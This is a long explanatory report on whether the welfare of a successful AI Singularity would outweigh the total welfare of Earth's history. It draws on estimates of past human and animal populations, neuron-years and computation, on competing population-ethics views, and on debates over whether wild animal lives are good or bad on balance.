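# The value of a successful Singularity compared with the total welfare of Earth's history

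## What is being compared, and in what units?

Philosophers who study the very long-term future have tried to estimate how much welfare it could contain, and how that compares with the welfare of everything that has lived on Earth so far. Welfare means how well or badly a life goes for the being that lives it. Much of this work rests on the claim that a good outcome from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could hold far more welfare than all of Earth's past. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) puts the number of people who have lived to date at about 100 billion, and the number still to come, averaged over the possible futures, at around 10³⁰ (a 1 followed by thirty zeros). That is ten billion billion future people for each past one.

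Newberry's ratio leaves out animals. Kahane estimates in *Was Evolution Worth It?* that quadrillions, perhaps quintillions, of sentient beings (beings that can feel) suffered in the course of evolution, and adds that the real number may well be larger. So the gap between the future and all of Earth's past is narrower than the gap between future and past people. How much narrower depends on how many animals have lived and how much each one's experience counts.

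Some people make the comparison just to get a sense of scale. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes of a possible future beside which "all of history thus far will seem the merest prelude". Others want to know whether history, with all its suffering, will turn out to have been worth it. The estimates also matter for deciding what to prioritize now. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Astronomical waste* puts rough numbers on an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. A decade's delay in using the universe's resources might lose a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) over the same decade loses a thousandth of it in expectation. On those numbers, eliminating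 the risk is worth about a million times as much as avoiding the delay.

### The Singularity, and a successful one

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

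Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the Singularity its present name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and compared it to the rise of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds greater than human ones would bring another such jump. Vinge thought they might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology, and would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Here, "Singularity" means a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, which transforms what civilisation can do.

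Vinge also thought that at the Singularity "our models must be discarded", which makes it hard to estimate what comes after. People who try usually forecast as little behaviour as possible and work from physical limits instead, such as how much power the Sun puts out, how many stars a civilisation could reach, and how long those stars will burn. These limits apply to a superhuman civilisation as much as to a human one, but they don't show what a superhuman civilisation would choose to do.

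AI has not reached that point in late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models are rapidly improving at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Good's feedback loop may have started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at the company is roughly twice as fast as before (the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times), probably mainly because AI now does AI research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

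Good's argument does not show that the result would be a happy one. Vinge thought that the physical extinction of humanity was possible and might not be the scariest outcome, since a superhuman system could keep human-level minds as components for tasks as dull as signal processing. A *successful* Singularity is therefore one after which civilisation survives and its resources go largely to things of real value.

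Humanity could survive in a future that has little value. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes "value extinction", in which some form of humanity lives on but an AI runs the future according to values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. *Better Futures*, from the research group Forethought, separates the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century ("Surviving") from the expected value of the future given survival ("Flourishing"). It puts the first above 80 percent and the second below 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. At exactly 80 and 10 percent, the expected value of the future is 8 percent of the best feasible one. Guaranteed survival would raise that to 10 percent, while perfect flourishing with the same odds of survival would raise it to 80 percent. If those guesses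 are roughly right, survival is only a small part of what a "successful" Singularity requires.

### The arithmetic

The same formula serves for the past and for any one possible future:

welfare = number of beings × years each one lives × welfare weight × average welfare per year

The welfare weight converts an animal's or a machine's experience into human units. One calculates a separate product for each kind of being, then adds the products together. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* presents the same idea as a graph of humanity's value over time, with years along the bottom and value per year up the side. The area under the curve is the value of the whole history. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve is the happiness at that moment minus the suffering. The formula multiplies averages, which replaces the curve with a rectangle of the same area.

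Number and duration are easy to estimate, at least for people. The end notes to *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the long-term future, give 117 billion humans and 3.7 trillion years of human life so far, or about 32 years each. Newberry instead counts whole lives, multiplying the number a place can support per century by the number of centuries. If humanity stays on Earth at 11 billion people for a million years, this gives about 100 trillion lives. In this method, a future life lasts roughly a century, while past lives lasted about a third as long on average, so counting lives understates future experience relative to past experience by a factor of about three. That error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

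(The 100 trillion figure is already a thousand times the number of past people, and it requires no Singularity at all. What advanced AI would open up is the much larger futures, through digital persons, meaning minds that run on computers and whose welfare counts morally, and through easier settlement of space.)

It is harder to decide how much weight an animal's welfare should get relative to a human's. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) discusses a proposal from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to count a mouse as one fiftieth of a human. It also considers weighting by cortical neurons, of which a human has about 2,875 times as many as a mouse. The choice between these two weights changes the total for mice by a factor of nearly sixty, and neither is obviously unreasonable.

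Average welfare is the only factor that can be negative, so it determines whether the total is positive or negative. The first three factors affect only the total's size. A long and crowded past could therefore add up to an enormous negative total even if the average life in it was only slightly bad.

Estimates of future welfare usually use human-life-equivalents, each equal to the welfare of one typical human life. Newberry simply assumes that this unit will still be meaningful over cosmological timescales, when the beings in question may be nothing like humans. This is a big assumption, but the calculation requires some common unit.

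### Probabilities, and what could exist

Unlike the past, the future could still go many ways, so each scenario's total has to be weighted by its probability. The expected value is the sum of these weighted totals. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future with 1,000 good lives and a 90% chance of a future with only 10. The expected number of good lives is 100 + 9 = 109, although neither future contains 109 and the more likely one contains only 10.

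Real estimates have the same structure but use much larger numbers, so people work in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and multiplying quantities means adding their exponents. Newberry estimates that a humanity spread across the Solar System would have about 10²⁷ future lives. For someone who gives that future a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶), it still contributes 10²¹ expected lives, ten million times the roughly 10¹⁴ in the Earth-bound future that the same person thinks nearly certain. A scenario that will almost certainly never happen can therefore supply nearly all of an expected value. Whether this is an insight or a reason to doubt the method depends a good deal on how far one trusts the one-in-a-million estimate.

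What could exist is different from what anyone should expect to exist. Bostrom's well-known estimates cover what known physics would permit. Newberry points out that nobody had seriously tried to estimate the expected number before. Mogensen makes a similar point about Ord, whose hopeful account of the future concerns, in Ord's phrase, "potential, not prophecy". A pessimist could agree about the potential and still predict that humanity will waste it.

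The welfare of a successful Singularity is a conditional quantity, since it assumes that things go well. To get the expected welfare from developing very powerful AI, one has to multiply that quantity by the chance of success and then add the contribution of the failures. Human extinction would contribute little or nothing, but a future full of miserable minds would contribute a very large negative number.

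### Adding up across lives

All of this assumes that welfare adds up across lives. From here on, this report assumes the total view, which holds that a world's value is the sum of the welfare in it, no matter who has it or when. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* starts from the same view and concludes, as others do throughout this literature, that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity in it comes from scenarios in which people or their successors settle space.

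The total view has several main rivals. The average view ranks outcomes by their average level of welfare. On critical-level views, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Prioritarian views give extra weight to the worse off. According to the procreation asymmetry, adding bad lives makes the world worse, but adding good ones does not make it better. Negative utilitarianism counts only the reduction of suffering.

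Whether we use the total or the average view can change which outcome is better, as an example from Tarsney and Thomas shows. Ten billion people exist, each with welfare 1. One option raises all of them to 2. Another leaves them as they are and creates some number of new people with welfare 1.5. On the total view, the second option is better once there are more than about 6.7 billion new people, because the sum then passes 20 billion. On the average view, it is never better, because the average stays below 1.5 however many people are added. On the average view, then, 10³⁰ lives need not be more valuable than a few billion. The total view has a well-known problem of its own, which is that it ranks a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller population of people who are all thriving.

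### More, better, or enough to outweigh

"Is the future bigger than the past?" can mean at least three things, and writers on the subject switch between them. The question can be whether the future or the past contains more experience, which of the two is better on balance, or whether the good in one outweighs the bad in the other.

These three questions can have different answers, as a small example shows. Suppose every unit of experience is either good or bad, by the same amount, and that the past held 100 good units and 110 bad ones, while the future will hold 5 good units and no bad ones. The past contains far more experience, 210 units to 5. The future is better on balance, +5 against −10, but not by enough to make up for the past, since the total is still −5. If the future instead held 1,000 good units, it would contain more experience than the past, be better on balance, and more than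 make up for the past. Astronomically large estimates are appealing partly because, on the total view and with a happy enough future, the three answers agree.

The same disagreement arises over a mixed future. One with 600 good units and 400 bad ones has a net value of +200, twenty times the size of the past deficit, but it contains almost four times as much suffering as the past did. Sotala and Gloor call a future an astronomical suffering outcome if even a small part of its population suffers so much that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. They note that a classical utilitarian could accept such a future if it contained even more happiness. People who think that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering could not accept it, and for them multiplication cannot settle whether the good outweighs the bad.

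"Worth it" is also ambiguous. When the philosopher Derek Parfit (2011) wrote in *On what matters* that he was inclined to think the human past had been worth it, he meant that it had held more happiness than suffering. Kahane contrasts this with a harder test, drawn from Bernard Williams's remarks on Nietzsche, which requires that the good could not realistically have come about without the horrors. He observes that the world of 1944 may have been good on balance, but something dreadful was happening in it that did not have to happen. For Kahane, a period of history has been worth it only if it passes both tests, and a huge and happy future directly helps it pass only the first. In a later volume, Parfit (2017) took an intermediate position, that our successors' lives might fail to justify past suffering but still give everyone reason to be glad that the universe exists.

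Someone deciding whether to protect the future may not need to settle any of this. Mogensen sets aside whether history so far has been worth it, and compares only possible worlds that share the actual past but differ in whether humanity survives. On the total view, the past contributes the same amount to both worlds, so it doesn't affect which is better.

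## How much life and experience has Earth's history contained?

Comparing the future with the past requires a total for the past. Almost no counts were made at the time, so people estimate how many creatures of a given kind were alive at a typical moment, then multiply by how long that kind has existed. The total depends much more on how they weigh one kind against another than on the population estimates. Humans are the easiest kind to start with.

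### Humans

The most widely quoted figure comes from *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation, has been updating since 1995. The latest version, with data from November 2022, gives about 117 billion births. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, sets a population for each of a dozen or so later dates, and assumes steady growth in between. It then applies a birth rate to each period: 80 births a year per 1,000 people up to 1 CE, about 60 for most of the time until 1750, and less after that. Nearly half of the births (55 billion) fall before 1 CE, and PRB admits that little is known about population size in that period.

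PRB's birth rates look too high. In a population that is barely growing, births match deaths, and the yearly death rate is one divided by life expectancy, so a rate of 80 per 1,000 implies a life expectancy of 12.5 years. PRB supports this with an estimate of 10 or 12 years for Iron Age France. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) objects that no scholarly source documents a stable population with a life expectancy that low. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25 years, and skeletons from medieval Japan suggest 24. With life expectancies of 24 years for farming peoples and 30 for hunter-gatherers, the total comes to 66 billion births, with a plausible range of 54 to 83 billion. The weakest inputs are the population figures for before 10,000 BC, which the author says the AI model Claude "mostly guessed", but that era adds only about 3 billion births.

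This dispute hardly affects the total amount of human experience. That total can be measured in person-years (one person living for one year), which are the population multiplied by time, however fast people replaced one another. PRB's populations add up to about 2.1 trillion person-years and Random Lives' to about 1.8 trillion, though their birth totals differ by almost a factor of two. Two direct sums of the population curve are slightly lower. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the funnel of human experience* (2018) gets 1.65 trillion, counting from 50,000 BC, and *A timeline of human experience* gets 1.7 trillion, while noting that another writer's method gives 3.2 trillion. The 3.7 trillion in the end notes to *What We Owe the Future* is also high. Two trillion (2 × 10¹²) is a reasonable round figure. On Eukaryote Writes Blog's numbers, half of human experience came after 1309, and people alive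 in 2018 had lived 15 percent of it.

### Animals

Tarsney and Thomas wanted a safe lower limit on the number of past animals, for an argument about average-welfare views. They made two counts:

10¹¹ mammals × 66 million years × 0.1 births per animal per year = 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals

10¹³ vertebrates × 500 million years × 0.1 births per animal per year = 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates

The first count begins with the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and the second shortly after the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main animal groups appeared. Even the smaller total is more than five million times PRB's count of humans.

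Tarsney and Thomas call the first count "extremely conservative" and the second "perhaps still objectionably conservative". Both use low estimates of today's animal populations, which have long been declining. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that the total weight of wild mammals halved between 1900 and 2000 alone. The assumed birth rate is also low. They found no data good enough to estimate it for wild animals as a whole, so they assumed 0.1 a year, which implies an average life of ten years. Mice and small fish have much shorter lives, and if the true average were one year, both totals would be ten times larger. The mammal count leaves out all mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs, and neither count includes insects or crustaceans, which may well be able to feel.

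Other sources mostly support these population estimates. Live Science's *How many animals have ever existed on Earth?* gives about 130 billion mammals besides humans, and up to 428 billion birds. Its figure of 3.5 trillion fish, however, is only about a third of the 10¹³ that Tarsney and Thomas treat as safe. Reducing Suffering, a website that compiles animal numbers, puts fish at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ or more, and mentions a claim that bristlemouths, a group of tiny deep-sea fish, could alone number 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. If there are only 3.5 trillion fish, the vertebrate total falls to about 2 × 10²⁰, a small change on this scale.

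Invertebrates make a much bigger difference. In 2023 Yuval Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the world's soils contain about 10¹⁹ arthropods (mites, springtails, insects and their relatives), give or take a factor of two. If the population had stayed at that level for the last 470 million years and each animal had lived for a year, about 5 × 10²⁷ would have lived in total. Live Science estimates 4.5 × 10²⁷ for animals of all kinds, but the agreement is a coincidence. It multiplies the number of insects alive today by the number of insect species that have ever existed, without accounting for how long each species lasted or how fast its members bred.

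Nematodes (tiny worms) are more numerous still. If about 4 × 10²⁰ were alive at any time over the same period, they would have lived nearly 2 × 10²⁹ nematode-years in total. At two months per life, that would be over 10³⁰ nematodes. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed on Earth. The bottom of that range is plausible for animals, but the top could only be a count of microbes, since about 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived.

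### Neuron-years

A typical nematode has around 302 neurons, while a human has about 86 billion. Most people would hesitate to count a year of nematode life equally with a year of human life. One alternative is to count neurons instead of animals. A neuron-year is one neuron living for one year, so for a given number of living neurons, the total doesn't depend on how long each animal lives or how many animals the neurons are divided among.

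The main attempt to add these up is Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018), which the AI researcher Paul Christiano commissioned. It first estimates how many neurons are alive today and finds that three groups contribute most of them, in similar amounts.

Samples from the top ten centimetres of soil at 12 sites around the world held an average of 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil. One estimate doubles this number to allow for nematodes living deeper, which gives 3 × 10²⁰ in all the world's soils. Surveys of the sea floor add another 9 × 10¹⁹ small animals, most of them nematodes. At 302 neurons each, these animals have about 1.2 × 10²³ neurons in total. Older studies reported several million nematodes per square metre both on land and on the sea floor, which would roughly double this total.

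For land arthropods, the author started from 10¹⁹ animals, the same number Rosenberg and colleagues later found. Nearly all of these are mites and springtails. Nobody has counted a springtail's neurons, but scaling down from a fruit fly by body size gives about 5,800 per animal, or 6 × 10²² for the whole group. Between 1 and 5 percent of the animals are larger, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (100,000 to 200,000), they add another 10²² to 10²³. The 2023 survey also supports this split, with mites and springtails making up about 95 percent of the animals.

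Fish neurons are harder to estimate because the starting figure is the total weight of fish in the oceans, about ten billion tons. If uncaught fish come in the same sizes as caught ones, fish have about 4 × 10²² neurons in total. If uncaught fish are all the size of bristlemouths, which weigh a third of a gram and have five million neurons each, the total is about 1.4 × 10²³. The lower figure seems safer, because the higher one requires nearly 3 × 10¹⁶ fish, almost thirty times the top of Reducing Suffering's stated range. Birds, reptiles, wild mammals, krill and humans together add very little.

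The low ends add up to 2.29 × 10²³ neurons. To get from the present to all of history, the author multiplied by the 470 million years since insects evolved:

2.29 × 10²³ neurons × 4.7 × 10⁸ years = 1.08 × 10³² neuron-years

This estimate assumes that the soil was fully populated from the time of the first insects, which is too generous because insects diversified much later, around the time they began to fly. It also leaves out everything that lived before the first insects, and the author hoped that the two errors would roughly cancel.

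The high bound starts at the Cambrian explosion, 540 million years ago, and assumes that the number of neurons has risen and fallen with the mass of multicellular life. The author read that mass off a published graph at 100-million-year intervals, scaled today's number of neurons in proportion, and got 6.84 × 10³² neuron-years. Plants, which have no neurons, make up most of the mass, so this bound largely follows their history. It's a guess at how much animal life the planet could feed, and there may be no better one.

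The result is 1 to 7 × 10³² neuron-years, with roughly another factor of ten of uncertainty and some slips in the calculation. Vertebrates account for only 1.5 to 5 × 10³¹ of these, nearly all from fish. The author counts fish from 360 million years ago because the large numbers of predatory fish at that time suggest that they had plenty to eat. Humans account for 1.7 × 10²³ neuron-years (two trillion person-years at 86 billion neurons each), at most about two billionths of the total.

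### Computation

Other researchers added up the computation that nervous systems performed, to estimate how much computing power it would take to produce human-level AI by rerunning evolution. They counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step such as one multiplication. The similar term FLOPS means floating-point operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom deliberately made a high estimate. They assumed that each of 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals. Over a billion years, that comes to 10³⁴ neuron-years, between 15 and 90 times Eukaryote Writes Blog's total. They estimated that simulating this within a single year would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. (Based on their own inputs, the low end seems to be nearer 10³⁴, since their simplest model of a neuron needs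 about one operation per second.) The range is wide because of uncertainty about how much detail of a neuron a simulation has to include, not about the number of animals.

Ajeya Cotra made a simpler calculation in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes it in full. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode and performed 10,000 operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. That makes 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

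In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to set an upper limit on this total using the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. They converted that energy into operations, which gave limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a whole human body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a human brain. Both limits are slightly below the estimate they were supposed to cap, so either the estimate or the limits must be wrong, but the gap is less than a factor of ten, which is small for this subject.

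Sempere argues against Cotra that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, since neurons respond to their surroundings. This could increase the computation needed to produce AI by many orders of magnitude. It does not change how much experience there was in the past, because simulating a pond would add no experience beyond that of the creatures in it.

Cotra's numbers give humans a much larger share than neuron counts do. She estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the seven billion people in her calculation perform about 7 × 10²⁴, almost as many as all the nematodes. Living humans have less than 1 percent as many neurons as nematodes do. The results differ because she assigns about 12,000 operations per second to each human neuron and only about 33 to each nematode neuron. A person would therefore equal about 350 times as many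 worms if experience depends on how much processing a brain does than if it depends on how many neurons the brain has.

### Weighing one species against another

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to estimate welfare more directly than counts of neurons or operations do, by using "welfare ranges". An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst it can feel, on a scale where the human range is 1. The median estimates are 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.056 for salmon, 0.031 for shrimps and 0.002 for silkworms.

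These weights are far higher for animals than weights based on neuron counts. A chicken has about 220 million neurons, roughly 0.25% of the human number, so its welfare range is about 130 times what its neuron count alone would suggest. *Scale of the welfare of various animal populations* multiplies the ranges by today's populations, assuming that wild animals' experiences are as intense, relative to their range, as those of humans. On this basis, the welfare of wild mammals, whether positive or negative, is about 44 times as large as humanity's, and that of wild fish about 4,400 times as large. All wild mammals together have fewer neurons than humanity.

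The same analysis gives nematodes a total 25 million times humanity's, but it relies on the author's guess that their welfare range is 0.0002, one tenth of a silkworm's. That is more than 50,000 times what they would get if welfare range were proportional to neuron count, given 302 neurons per nematode.

The table below applies each kind of weight to the whole of history and gives the totals in human-years, where one human-year is the amount of experience in a year of a typical human life. The first two rows use populations of 3.9 × 10²⁰ nematodes and 10¹⁹ soil arthropods over 470 million years. The figures measure only the amount of experience, not whether the lives were good.

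| Weight | Past experience, in human-years | Multiple of humanity's own 2 × 10¹² | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every animal-year counts the same | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10¹⁷ | Nematodes |
| Welfare ranges, with the guess for nematodes | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | Nematodes, then arthropods |
| Neurons (Eukaryote Writes Blog) | 1 to 8 × 10²¹ | 600 million to 4 billion | Nematodes, arthropods and fish |
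| Operations (Cotra) | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 million | Nematode-like animals |
| Cortical neurons, mammals only (Tarsney and Thomas) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | About 1,000 | Small mammals |

The bottom row comes from Tarsney and Thomas's reply to people who think simple animals should count for less. They start with 6.6 × 10¹⁸, which they call a number of mammals but which is actually a number of mammal-years (10¹¹ × 66 million). They treat all wild mammals as mice and divide by 2,875, the ratio of human to mouse cortical neurons. Assuming a human life lasts a century, the result equals 2.3 × 10¹³ human lives, still thousands of times the present human population. So even someone who ignores every fish, bird and insect, and discounts mice this heavily, should think that most past experience was not human.

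Beyond that, the rows have little in common. The top and bottom totals differ by fourteen orders of magnitude, whereas disputes over how many fish there are, or when insects became common, change the totals by only one or two. The neuron figure is perhaps the most natural one to use from here on, since it covers all animals with nervous systems and has been worked out in detail. It equals roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ human lives of a century each. But using it to measure experience assumes that twice as many neurons means twice as much experience, which nobody has shown.

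A small change to that assumption can greatly change the result. Suppose the welfare at stake in a year of a creature's life is proportional to the energy it uses at rest, raised to some power. A creature that uses ten times as much energy then counts ten times as much if the power is 1, about three times as much if it is 0.5, and about thirty times as much if it is 1.5. A resting human uses about 83 watts, and a soil bacterium about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. There are around 3 × 10²⁹ bacteria and similar microbes in the soil, or nearly 4 × 10¹⁹ for every person.

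With a power of 1, the microbes together count about 1,400 times as much as humanity; with 0.5, more than 200 billion times as much; and with 1.5, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Few people believe that bacteria feel anything, and one could give them a weight of zero. But the choice of power also matters, though less, for nematodes, mites and fish, which do have nervous systems. Smaller creatures are more numerous, so the total depends on whether the weight falls faster than the numbers rise. Better soil surveys can improve the population estimates, but they can't determine how fast the weight should fall.

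## Was that history good or bad on balance?

Humans account for only a tiny share of past experience, so whether the past was good on balance depends on wild animals. Many philosophers who have written about this think most wild animals have lives worse than no life at all. Their main reason is how most species reproduce.

### Many young, few survivors

A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a brood, and a scallop can release two million at a time. In a roughly stable population, only about one offspring per parent survives to breed. Most of the others starve or are eaten long before they mature. Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, accepted that an animal that avoids starvation and finds a mate probably has a good life, but found it "difficult to imagine a positive welfare" for the rest.

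Ng gave an example of how the negative welfare of animals that die young can outweigh the positive welfare of those that survive. Suppose an adult has ten young, of which three survive with a lifetime welfare of +2 each and seven die young with −1 each. The total is 6 − 7 = −1. If the adult has only five young and two survive, the total is 4 − 3 = +1. Survivors still have +2 each and those that die young still have −1 each, but the total is higher because fewer die young.

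Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, argued that people miss this because they picture adult tigers and elephants, which have few young and look after them. Nearly all invertebrates, and most fish and amphibians, have a great many young and do not care for them. Horta considered the objections that many of these young may be too simple to feel anything and that a life lasting only moments cannot contain much suffering. He replied that the number of young is large enough to overcome both objections.

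He illustrated this with the cod in the Gulf of Maine. Suppose a million adults each lay two million eggs, one egg in ten becomes a young fish, there is a one-in-ten chance that young fish can feel, and each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. The expected suffering is then 200 billion seconds, or about 6,300 years, every time the cod breed.

This calculation leaves out enjoyment. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, added it for a single pair of cod. Their two million eggs produce about 2.3 days of suffering, while the two young that survive live for 16 years each, or 11,680 days between them. Browning and Veit put the intensity of the suffering at 100 and the survivors' average enjoyment at just 0.1:

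suffering: 2.3 days × 100 = 230

enjoyment: 11,680 days × 0.1 = 1,168

Enjoyment is about five times as large as suffering in this example (the stated figure of over eight times seems to be a slip). But the calculation includes only one spawning, and Horta assumed that cod breed every year. After about five spawnings, suffering equals enjoyment, and after sixteen it is three times as large. If the survivors' average enjoyment is 1 instead of 0.1, enjoyment is three times as large as suffering even after sixteen spawnings. Nobody has measured these intensities, so the example can't show which is larger.

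In *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, Horta (2015) makes the argument with more concessions. He grants that some animals die before they can feel, some die quickly, and some enjoy themselves a little first. He still thinks suffering far outweighs enjoyment, because even mild suffering adds up over enough individuals. That is true, but so does mild enjoyment. He also points out that many people count an early death as a harm in itself, even a painless one. On the total view, a painless early death is a loss only because the animal misses out on later good experiences, and it does not make the total negative.

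### Ng's model and its correction

Ng also tried to derive the conclusion mathematically. In his model, pleasure rewards behaviour that helps an animal reproduce, and pain punishes behaviour that doesn't. The gap between the two motivates the animal. A larger reward with no punishment could create the same gap, but Ng assumed that both feelings use up resources, and that each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last. Combining a moderate pleasure with a moderate pain therefore takes fewer resources than producing one large pleasure.

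Now suppose that *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds. Call the successful animal's enjoyment E and each failing animal's suffering S. Natural selection favours the largest possible E + S within a fixed budget:

cost of E + *n* × cost of S = budget

Suffering takes more resources than enjoyment here because *n* animals have to produce it, while only one produces enjoyment. At the best split, the last unit of resources used for suffering must therefore produce *n* times as much feeling as the last unit used for enjoyment. Since returns diminish, this requires using fewer resources for each animal's suffering than for the successful animal's enjoyment, so S is smaller than E. Ng saw a kind of fairness between species in this result, because each failure hurts less, relative to the pleasure of success, where failure is more likely.

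The proof failed at the next step. Ng drew the curves for two failures per success, and in his drawing the suffering from two failures exceeded the enjoyment from one success. He concluded that total suffering (*n* × S) exceeds total enjoyment (E) whenever returns diminish and the two feelings take about the same resources to produce. He called this the Buddhist Premise. In 2019 Ng and another economist, Zach Groff (also known as Zach Freitas-Groff), published a correction. Diminishing returns do make S smaller than E, but S can be more than *n* times smaller, in which case total enjoyment exceeds total suffering.

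Suppose 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds. If feeling grows with the cube root of the resources used to produce it, the successful animal enjoys 10 times as much as each failing one suffers, so total suffering exceeds total enjoyment by 100 to 10. If feeling grows with those resources to the power of ¾, the successful animal enjoys a million times as much, and enjoyment exceeds suffering by 1,000,000 to 100. With a square root, the two totals are equal. In general, suffering is sure to dominate if the *square* of the amount of feeling has diminishing returns to resources. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* says there is no obvious intuition about whether this holds.

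Groff also tried a logarithmic function, because people perceive quantities such as the length of a line roughly logarithmically. Either suffering or enjoyment could still be larger, and a higher death rate could shift the balance in either direction. For example, if feeling equals the natural logarithm of one plus the amount spent, and the budget is 100, total suffering is nearly five times total enjoyment when 50 young fail per success, but enjoyment is larger when 95 fail.

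The correction does not show that animals enjoy more than they suffer, or that the rest of the model is right. Freitas-Groff's *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* lists several reasons to think it isn't: ecosystems keep changing, evolution has to build on whatever came before, and suffering and enjoyment are hard to define. Michelle Graham, responding to Freitas-Groff's talk, illustrated the second reason with the human spine, which nobody would design for an animal that walks upright. Pleasure and pain may be just as far from optimal.

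The simpler argument from early death doesn't depend on the proof, and Groff says the correction doesn't directly challenge it. But the correction suggests a reason to doubt it, because natural selection would only weakly favor a painful death for an animal that is almost certain to die whatever it does. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* replies that this reasoning fails for large categories of animal experience. Graham raised a different problem for Ng's starting point: most ants never reproduce, so failing to breed is not always a sign of a bad life.

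### What wild lives might contain

Browning and Veit think writers on wild animals list the sources of suffering in detail and pass over the pleasures. Hunger is unpleasant, but it leads to eating, which feels good, and cold leads to curling up somewhere warm. Animals also play, explore, court and look after their young. Birds seem to enjoy singing, judging by the opioids their brains release.

Even deaths may be less bad than they look. Predators usually kill quickly, because prey that isn't dead might escape. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. The explorer David Livingstone described being caught by a lion as "dreamy", and noticed his injuries only after he had escaped. But this pain relief helps an animal much less if it takes days or weeks to die of hunger or disease, and Browning and Veit accept that those deaths may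 involve more suffering overall.

They also suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys existing has more reason to keep itself alive. Ng had assumed instead that animals feel neutral most of the time, because feelings use up resources. Animals that reach adulthood spend most of their lives neither mating nor dying, so a faint background pleasure could add more to the total than all the intense moments.

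None of this shows that wild lives are good on average, and Browning and Veit don't claim that it does. They think that without measurements people are relying on intuitions, which can go either way. Those measurements are still missing. Wild Animal Initiative's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) describes the organisation as still developing baseline knowledge of what wild animals' lives are like. In addition, most of the examples in this debate are fish, rats and large mammals, whereas nematodes and mites make up much of past animal life by neuron count. Nobody knows whether the total welfare of the past is positive or negative.

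### Kahane's deficit

Kahane is more pessimistic. In *Was Evolution Worth It?* he adds up value across lives, treats animal welfare mainly as pleasure minus pain, and assumes that nothing had value before the first creature that could feel. Citing Ng and Horta, he argues that evolutionary history was probably bad overall because so many animals die young. He concludes that the planet's total value was far below zero by the time humans appeared.

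He calls the case "nearly conclusive" if fish can feel, since fish have the most young. This seems too confident. Kahane says the survivors could make up for all the early deaths if their lives were "incredibly good", which he finds unlikely. But the cod example shows that the survivors' lives might need to be only mildly good, because they last so much longer.

Kahane doubts that humanity has made up for any deficit left by animal suffering, even granting that human history has been good on the whole. He leaves factory farming aside as too recent to have made a dramatic difference. Animals vastly outnumber us. By neuron count, the past contains at least 600 million times as much experience as humanity has had. If the average moment of that experience was 1 percent as bad as the average human moment has been good, the deficit is at least six million times everything humans have contributed.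 Even if only mammals count, weighted by their cortical neurons, the deficit is about ten times humanity's contribution.

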